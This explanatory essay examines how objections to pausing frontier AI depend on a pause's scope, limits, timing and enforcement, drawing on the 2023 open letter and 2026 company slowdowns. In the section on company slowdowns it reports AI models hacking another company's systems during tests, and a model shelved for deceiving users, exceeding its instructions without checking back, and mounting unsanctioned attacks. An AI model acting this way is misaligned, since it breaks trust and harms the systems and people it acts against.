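# How objections to pausing frontier AI depend on the pause's design and enforcement

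## What a pause consists of, and the objections raised against it

A pause on frontier AI is a deliberate halt or slowdown in building the most capable general-purpose AI models. The open letter that made the idea famous in 2023 asked laboratories to voluntarily stop their largest training runs for six months. A later draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would halt progress worldwide and also restrict chips and research. By 2026 many people in the field had started to talk about "pacing" instead. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses that word for any intervention that delays AI of a given capability, whether by slowing development or stopping it.

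Critics give several reasons for thinking a pause would backfire. Each reason assumes a particular kind of pause, and these assumptions are hard to see without some idea of what goes into a model.

### What goes into a frontier model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a web of numerical connections that a training program adjusts a little each time the network gets something wrong. Nobody writes its abilities in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or correct answers to mathematics and coding tasks. Running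 the finished model is called inference, and it has become more important because recent models do better when they have more computing power to reason through a problem before answering.

Compute is the computing power that all of this uses. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and usually measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which takes the figure from the same report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

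Most of what an AI company spends on compute for development goes to work other than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the share was roughly 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments to find out which ideas work, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, the estimates have wide error bars, and they measure dollars rather than operations, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three.

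The experiments lead to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let developers train a more capable model with the same compute. Companies with few chips depend on it heavily. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with less compute try to close the gap by using what they have more efficiently. They can also use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation takes little compute, but it requires that someone has already built the stronger model.

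In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites a 2024 estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. On that estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, if the leading developer stopped and a rival with a tenth of its compute carried on, the rival would catch up in just over two years, because making up a factor of ten takes a little over three halvings. A rival with a hundredth of the compute would need about four and a half years. These figures assume that algorithmic progress continues at the same pace. Carlsmith expects a real pause to slow it, since there would be less compute for experiments, but he also notes that AI systems doing the research could speed it up.

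### Why some researchers want delay

The basic case for a pause is that making AI systems safe takes time. If developers build each generation of models before anyone has learned to control the previous one, they may eventually build something that nobody can control. In the worst case, humanity loses its power over its own future or dies out. Much of the relevant research is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to want and do what their makers intend. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may end up doing most of this research, and that it would still matter how long they had to do it.

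This argument is unlikely to persuade someone who finds loss of control far-fetched. Other reasons for delay include biological weapons, mass unemployment and the chance that a small group uses AI to seize power.

Supporters disagree on how long the delay should be. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research non-profit that Lifland writes for, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people now alive and mostly found much shorter delays to be best, often months or a few years, with the best time to pause being after the dangerous system exists but before anyone deploys it widely.

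### The four choices in a pause design

A pause design specifies whom the pause binds, what it limits, when it starts and ends, and how anyone checks and enforces it.

The smallest pause is one company's decision to slow down. If the company has a lead, it can use that lead for safety work and still be ahead at the end, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. A national law binds every developer in one country, an agreement can bind several states (usually the United States and China are proposed), and a global treaty tries to bind everyone. These differences in scope are large in practice. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably accounted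 for less than half, so a promise by those five developers to pause would have left a great many chips in other hands. Their share may be higher now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster than the rest of the world.

A pause could limit large training runs, usually defined as those above some number of FLOP. It could also limit the compute that companies use for research experiments, the manufacture and sale of chips, or research itself, including the study of new training methods. Compute is easier to monitor than research on algorithms because advanced chips come from a supply chain that depends on a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and big data centres draw a lot of power. Research on algorithms leaves much less physical evidence, although for now it needs plenty of compute for experiments.

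A pause can begin on a set date or after a trigger, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test, and it can last for a fixed term or until someone meets a condition for lifting it. Lifland separates unconditional pacing, such as a standing cap on research compute, from conditional pacing, which applies only while a risk assessment or capability threshold requires it. Conditional pacing could slow one company but not its competitor. Carlsmith suspects that a single "pause" is the wrong picture, and would prefer a standing system in which developers have to show that each next step is safe before taking it.

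A promise to pause is the weakest form of enforcement. Domestic law adds inspectors, courts and penalties. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this option, because the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could work in much the same way. Rival states have no neutral regulator between them, so a treaty needs verification, meaning some way for one party to gain justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Lifland divides the verification of computing power into two tasks. Auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what their owner says, and that there are no other chips they can't see. If a government expels the inspectors, the other parties may be left with the threat of a cyberattack or a military strike on its data centres.

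These choices can determine whether someone supports a pause. Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, judged pauses differently in his 2023 essay *We're not ready* depending on how well they would be enforced, whether they would outlast a change of government, and whether they covered hardware and algorithms.

### Nine objections and what they assume

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or just the campaign for one, could do harm. Some are political, such as radicalising activists or discrediting warnings. The nine objections below come up often in the debate, and each is valid only if some assumption behind it is true.

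- The race objection says that those who pause lose their lead to less careful rivals. Scott Alexander summarised it in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*: if America stops and China doesn't, China catches up, and among companies the ones that care most about safety are the likeliest to obey. It needs a capable rival whom the pause does not bind.
- The relocation objection is that restricted work moves to places without the rule, or goes underground. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, imagined illegal laboratories inside a pausing country that rent their hardware abroad, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). There has to be somewhere to go, with enough chips and skilled people to make the move worthwhile.
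- According to the substitution objection, progress continues through whatever input the pause leaves unlimited. Stop the large training runs, and companies put the compute into experiments, post-training or inference. This assumes that the free inputs can do much of the work of the restricted one.
- The overhang objection concerns the end of the pause. Unused chips or ideas pile up, and capabilities jump when the limit comes off. Two things must hold: something useful keeps accumulating during the pause, and developers can put it to use quickly afterwards. When the thing that accumulates is better methods, Lifland calls it a "software overhang".
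- The safety-research objection is that work on making AI safe stalls without new frontier models to study. *AI pause will likely backfire* put this in terms of the leading model of its day: researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or something weaker. The premise is that existing models can't teach researchers enough, and that the pause keeps better ones from them.
- The power objection is about the enforcer. Whoever has the authority to stop AI development everywhere could abuse it, and at the extreme the result is tyranny. It depends on enforcement requiring new and concentrated powers, beyond those that ordinary regulators already hold.
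- Under the permanence objection, a pause meant to be temporary never ends. For that to happen, the exit has to depend on a decision or a standard of proof that the people in charge can put off indefinitely.
- The lost-benefits objection counts what people go without in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, and advanced AI might save many of them. So it needs the delayed systems to be both beneficial and reasonably safe, and to arrive sooner without the pause.
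- The dilution objection is aimed at campaigners: they ask for a strong pause and get a weak and harmful one. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, expects American politicians to pass a domestic moratorium and leave the treaty for later. The argument requires that the easy half can pass without the hard half, and also that the easy half alone is worse than nothing.

### Testing an objection against a design

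Readers can check fairly mechanically whether an objection applies to a particular pause by identifying the objection's premise and seeing whether the pause's design makes it false. If it does, they can then ask what drawbacks the design has instead.

One example is the race objection, which Alexander returned to in March 2026 in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a short comic dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. A supporter proposes that America and China negotiate a mutual, enforceable pause. The opponent answers that America can't pause unilaterally because China would race ahead. The supporter explains again that the pause would be mutual, and gets the same answer.

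The opponent assumes that China would be free to continue. That would be true if America paused alone, but the supporter is proposing a pause that binds both countries. The opponent could still have a point, because either country might sign and then cheat. The objection then depends on enforcement, specifically how much either side could build in secret and how soon the other would notice, and the answers may well be discouraging. Unlike a unilateral pause, this design also requires inspectors to have access to data centres in both countries, and the power objection gets stronger as that access grows.

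Other objections do not apply at all under some designs. A company that slows down voluntarily needs no inspectors or police, so the power objection does not apply to it. Some objections remain just as strong when the design changes. If a pause delays a medical AI from 2030 to 2033, China's participation does not help the patients who die in between.

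## The 2023 letter: a voluntary six-month halt to large training runs

The best-known proposal for a pause is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI.

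### What the letter asked for

The signatories called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They did not define "more powerful". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. A pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but the FAQs did not name one. Very few developers could train anything that large, so in practice the request concerned a handful of companies.

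The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, but did not explain who would check compliance, or how. They wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, but this system was to be built alongside the pause, so it would probably not have existed when the pause began. If companies did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", but they did not specify which governments, for how long or with what penalties.

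During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It is unclear whether training could resume if the protocols weren't ready. The Institute expected the wider work on governance to take longer than six months.

The pause covered nothing else and placed no limits on chip makers. Companies could keep selling their existing models, run them on as many chips as they liked, experiment with new training methods and train models up to GPT-4's level.

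Several of the usual objections to a pause have little force against the letter's main request. A voluntary halt requires no power to enforce it and gives developers no reason to move abroad. Researchers could have kept studying GPT-4, so safety work would have gone at most a few months without a more capable model. These objections apply more strongly to the letter's fallback, a government moratorium, because it would need enforcement, and one that lasted until systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt might last a very long time.

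The race objection is stronger here, because any company could ignore the letter. The Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, which is plausible for rivals who were far behind. But training compute is currently growing about five times a year. At that rate, a company that carried on would increase its compute about 2.2 times in six months, enough to overtake a competitor with a small lead.

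### What companies and governments did

No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

OpenAI may have done roughly what the signatories wanted anyway. Altman told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported. He described the company's schedule but did not promise to keep to it, and nobody was in place to check. Meanwhile, Google was developing its next model, Gemini.

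At the same hearing, Altman said that OpenAI had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 after finishing its training, according to the U.S. Senate's official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that most people expected companies to need more than six months of preliminary work before their next big run, which would make the pause useless. The pause would also be harmless in that case, because a limit that stops nobody from training can't build up an overhang.

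At the end of May, Altman and other industry leaders who had not signed the letter did sign a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but did not commit to any particular policy. By the autumn, Alexander noted, the organisers of an online debate about pausing could not find a participant to defend the letter's design.

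Some critics thought there was nothing useful to do with six months in 2023. Others thought the pause would make things worse when it ended, an argument that also applies to many other pause designs.

### How a pause could lead to a jump

OpenAI had made a version of the overhang argument before the letter appeared. The signatories quoted a sentence from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* about eventually limiting the growth of compute for new models. But the same essay, reproduced on the forum LessWrong as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, also gives "less of a compute overhang" as a reason to think that building advanced AI soon would lead to a slower and safer transition. One commenter later asked why anyone worried about an overhang would raise money for chip factories, as Altman was doing. That is a fair question about OpenAI's motives, but the mechanism could be real regardless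 of them.

Suppose a company has finished the largest training run that a pause allows. It can't start a bigger one, but chip makers keep improving their chips and the company keeps buying them, partly to serve its customers. Its researchers also keep finding methods that get more out of each chip. After a while the company could train a much stronger model than the rules permit, and this gap is the overhang. When the limit ends, the company has little reason to train models of intermediate sizes first, so it trains the largest model it can, and so do its competitors.

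Alexander worries that a jump would present people with a far more powerful system all at once, whereas gradual progress lets them find and fix problems in fairly simple ones. A forum essay, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, gives a moratorium on large training runs as a direct example of how regulation could enlarge the overhang. The Substack writer felipecalerof revived the argument in 2026 in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calling the result a "snapback".

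The most careful treatment is AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, from a research group that studies how AI may develop. A limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only under two conditions:

1. The limit ends suddenly, or developers evade it.
2. Progress can largely catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

A limit can end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival and repeals it. The pause proposed in the letter could easily have ended suddenly too. The letter specifies only six months, with no schedule for what comes after, and any company could have broken the pause earlier. The shared protocols might have slowed the restart if the companies had agreed on them.

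The second condition is harder to judge. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models. In one, underlying progress continues during the pause, and companies jump to where they would have been once it ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay six months behind permanently. The truth is probably in between. Companies learn from each large run how to do the next, and new models bring in revenue, investment, staff and data, all of which speed up later work. A pause interrupts this process, so a full catch-up is unlikely.

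Whether a company can leap back to the curve also affects the race objection. A company that can leap back regains most of the lead it gave up by pausing, while one that can't loses its lead but doesn't make the feared jump. Alexander lists both the overhang and the lost lead as drawbacks of a simple pause. Both objections can be partly right, but a critic can't claim the full harm of each for the same company.

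### How large the jump could be

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If companies' capacity for large runs kept growing at this rate during a pause, and they could use all of it on the day the pause ended, training compute could jump about 2.2-fold (the square root of five) after a six-month pause and about 125-fold (5 × 5 × 5) after a three-year pause. If the cap were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for the model Grok 4, the first run after three years could use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

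If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, close to the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites, then after three years a developer with the same chips could get results that would once have required 27 times as much compute. The two factors multiply. The table shows how much larger the first run could be, in these terms, depending on what continues while large training runs are banned.

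| During the pause | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks grow, research continues | 3.9 times | 3,375 times |
| Chip stocks grow, research stops | 2.2 times | 125 times |
| Chip stocks frozen, research continues | 1.7 times | 27 times |
| Chip stocks frozen, research stops | No jump | No jump |

The letter belongs in the first row because it restricted neither chips nor research. Even in this case, the jump after the pause only brings a company to where it would have been without the pause, and the danger comes from getting there suddenly.

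A six-month pause would make the next jump in training compute noticeably, but not drastically, larger. A company that trains one flagship model a year already increases its training compute about fivefold each time, and a six-month delay would make the next increase about elevenfold. The timing also matters. As felipecalerof argues, a short pause does the most damage if the fast catch-up coincides with the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when time for safety work is most valuable. If the pause ends long before then, the overhang has time to wear off. By that reasoning, a six-month halt in 2023 would have done little harm or good.

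The three-year figures are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four to six times a year, which would mean growth of 64 to 216 times over three years. A bigger problem is that training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the past year, according to Epoch AI. If a company's largest run could grow only that fast, it would grow about 18 times in three years instead of 125.

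Companies have outpaced the chip supply partly by training for longer, but Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the economic limit on a run's length at about nine months, which frontier developers may reach around 2027. Developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips, and as that share rises, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total chip production. So 125 is probably too high for a pause that began now.

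The figure of 27 could be too low or too high. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to growth in compute, which a freeze on chips would stop. A freeze also doesn't fully rule out a jump in the compute used for a single training run. Final training runs use only a minority of research and development compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could still do a run several times larger by cancelling other work, though it could have done that before the pause too.

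### Why the jump might be smaller

The calculation assumes that companies can use their extra capacity immediately, but large training runs need large data centres. Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds roughly a year between planning a model and releasing it. Some data centres are built faster, such as xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days. Testing adds more time, as it did with GPT-4, although a company in a hurry could shorten it.

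These delays would prevent a jump only if companies waited for the pause to end before they started building. Under a training-only pause, they could build data centres throughout, use them to serve customers, and switch them to training the day the pause ended. So this reply is strong if the pause is repealed by surprise, when nobody has prepared, but weak if the end date is known, as with the letter's minimum of six months.

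A second reply is to lift the limit gradually. AI Impacts recommends a slowly rising ceiling, or a system of safety audits, over a ceiling that disappears all at once. A gradual lift addresses the first condition for an overhang, but it can take a long time. Suppose that after a three-year pause the ceiling rises tenfold a year, while the largest run that companies could do without it keeps growing fivefold a year. The 125-fold gap that built up during the pause then halves each year and takes about seven years to close. Throughout that time, someone has to enforce the ceiling against companies that could gain a great deal by breaking it.

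An earlier research pause ended gradually. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which were later relaxed. The Institute cited Asilomar as a model for its letter. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* draws the wider lesson that governments and institutions seldom remove restrictions completely. That pattern counts against a sudden jump, but it also supports the objection that a pause could become permanent. It offers little reassurance about a voluntary pause among companies, which could end whenever one of them decided to start training.

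The third reply is that a pause would weaken demand for chips, so fewer would accumulate. AI is one of the main markets for the graphics chips used in training, and the only one for some specialised chips. If investors expected no better models for years, they would presumably pay for fewer factories, and chip makers would learn less from production. felipecalerof calls this "overhang decay", and expects something like a five-year limit on research compute to cause it, but not a six-month pause.

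The growth in chip sales fits that view. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, compared with 2.5 times a year since 2024. Demand evidently matters a lot, but much of the demand in 2023 came from products already on sale, which the signatories did not want to withdraw. A six-month halt to larger training runs would probably have left most of the boom intact.

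The history of other technologies provides some evidence on the argument as a whole. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of progress for cases where something external stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and rapid growth followed. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft, which became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, though not quite enough to return to the pre-war trend.

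This is a reason to doubt that overhang is the normal result of a pause, but few technologies have had an input that grew as fast as AI compute. Land speed records also had little money behind them. An AI company with billions of dollars' worth of new chips would have a much stronger reason to use them quickly.

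## One company slows down on its own

No leading company paused in response to the 2023 letter, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for a while without a joint agreement. Competitors are free to ignore a pause by one company, so the race objection matters more here than any other objection.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

Two AI companies paused some training in the summer after accidents. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

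In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was unusually deceptive and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Cancelling the model was a real but limited sacrifice. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it left that model on the market. It also planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked on the safety failings, according to Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. So customers probably waited a month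 or two longer than planned for a better model.

Anthropic also made three commitments of its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the first in a September essay on slowing down and the other two in a November sequel.

- **Outside evaluators.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised a team from outside the company "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. By November they had started work.
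- **A 14-day waiting period.** Anthropic will wait two weeks between developing a new model and using it for AI research and development. Amodei calls this an experiment, and wants a longer period written into law.
- **A six-week delay.** Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly for better alignment and for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

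Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the six-week delay did not follow any particular incident. That makes it more interesting than the summer pauses, because Anthropic acted before something went wrong. But the delay applied only to pre-training, and the company's other research could continue. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it sets back dangerous capabilities by just two or three days.

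Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had finished one round of pre-training and was moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably blow the whistle. That may be right, but relying on a whistleblower is a weak form of verification.

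### Spending a lead and dropping out

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes between spending a lead and dropping out of the race.

A company that uses its lead to slow down can apply what it learns to the most capable models, but it has only as much time as it is ahead. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead if it stopped completely for six weeks. Carlsmith adds that a plan to get ahead first and slow down later can backfire, because it gives every company that follows it a reason to hurry now.

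Dropping out has no such time limit. A company might do it because it refuses to risk causing a catastrophe itself, even if someone else is likely to cause one anyway. It might also hope to reduce the pressure on others, and it could put more of its staff and chips into safety research that everyone could use. But the companies still in the race would keep creating the danger it was trying to avoid, and its influence over them would probably shrink as its models aged.

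Anthropic's promises have moved from something close to dropping out of the race towards delaying only while it has a lead. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whether or not it was ahead. Under the third version, from 2026, it promises to delay development as needed if it has a lead, until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or until it loses the lead.

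In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This could mean dropping out, but he gives no test for when the company should reach that conclusion. It would also have to reach it while earning a great deal of money from building AI.

### How strong the race objection is between companies

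The objection is most convincing when the company that slows down is more careful than its rivals. Customers can make it fall behind faster by switching to a competitor, as some users promised to do when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying they would move to Anthropic. Jackson points out that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta also have strong incentives to rush out their own models while a leader waits.

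A company's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries, but the example also works for companies. Suppose a company thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, slowing down raises the risk from 50% to 60%, so the company has a reason to race too. If the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and the company would have to value winning very highly to justify that.

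The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that two companies could both race even if both would rather go slowly, because each expects the other to race. A company that visibly slows down first might change that expectation. This won't work on a rival that thinks the risk is imaginary, because it would race regardless. It is also harder with five companies than with two, because a single holdout can keep the rest worried. Meta is one plausible holdout. According to Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part in a joint slowdown.

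Amodei's own answer to the race objection is a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and some recruits choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and he says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

There is some evidence that one company's example can spread. A few months after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The summer pauses are weaker evidence. OpenAI stopped some training and Anthropic soon disclosed a pause too, but both companies had just seen their models attack real systems, which might have prompted both pauses without any imitation.

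Rivals can also copy the hiring of evaluators much more easily than a long delay. A rival that hires evaluators loses very little ground, while one that stops training for six months could lose its place. The Race to the Top therefore seems more likely to spread safety practices than to slow the race. Mowshowitz (2026) also objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic speeds up its competitors by staying at the front and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

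Disclosure could help where setting an example doesn't, because rivals have less reason to suspect a trick if outsiders can confirm that a company has slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Rivals can plan around a delay only if they know about it in advance and trust that it will happen.

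Employees may be the strongest source of pressure on a company to slow down, because companies compete hard for them. But when more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter in July, they asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development, rather than asking their employers to slow down alone. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", a phrase Vanderpool quotes from a later lawsuit.

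The race objection holds in full against a company that drops out of the race. It is weaker against a company that uses its lead to pause, since that company can resume before anyone passes it, but such a pause will be short. The company's example and disclosures might extend the pause by some months if rivals slow down in response. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows rivals slowing down that much.

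### Why Amodei wants the government's help

Amodei does not expect one company's restraint to be enough. His September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone, and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
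3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step addresses the race objection directly, because competitors would slow down together. But Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and that government mediation would help.

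Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within a week of Amodei's essay. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs have no leaked emails, so they treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

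The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver against him, arguing that it proves the companies knew they were coordinating. Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and his policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs offer this as proof of intent.

These accusations are unproven, and the companies may well win. Still, a company that wants to lead by example is much safer legally if it slows down without saying what its rivals should do. Its example is more useful if it invites them to follow, but the plaintiffs are calling that invitation an offer.

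An antitrust exemption looked unlikely under the Trump administration, which dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies' profits. But a company might sincerely want both a law that binds everyone and permission to coordinate until there is one.

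Companies may not need a full antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Sharing research on how to test models is presumably much easier to defend than agreeing when to train the next one. Unfortunately, answering the race objection would take an agreement on when to train.

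### Whether a company should set its own pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, though he accepts that Amodei's concern is probably sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects the company to revise its commitments whenever they get in the way.

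Karpf is particularly sceptical of the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have the government behind them and can threaten heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic has no such power. Evaluators are hardly independent if the company's funders pay them as much as its own engineers, and Karpf thinks they will eventually apply for jobs there if they earn a fifth as much. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

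This is a good argument against relying on voluntary pauses, but it doesn't show that a company should keep going when it thinks slowing down would be safer. Evaluators without legal powers could still notice and report a broken promise, provided the company lets them publish. Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators everywhere, which would address part of the criticism. Karpf replies that Anthropic favours rules it already follows, because they cost its competitors more, but a sensible rule could also cost competitors more.

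Jackson reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI. He thinks it was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a private company should not have made that decision. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and GPT-6 Astra passed, and no regulator could overrule the company.

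### The objections that matter less

The objection that a pause would centralise power barely applies when one company restrains itself. Carlsmith traces the pressure to centralise power mainly to the need to make everyone slow down. Karpf has nearly the opposite worry, that a few executives already hold too much power and a voluntary pause leaves it with them.

A pause by one company is also unlikely to become permanent while competitors are gaining on it. If it did, the public would lose little, since rivals sell similar models. An overhang inside one company would not normally cause a sudden jump in the AI capabilities available to the world, because people would have spent the pause getting used to rivals' progress.

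When only one company slows down, relocation takes a milder form, because researchers can resign and join a nearby competitor instead of setting up a secret laboratory abroad. Substitution is a bigger problem. A company can postpone one kind of training and use the same people and chips for another, as Anthropic's delay illustrates.

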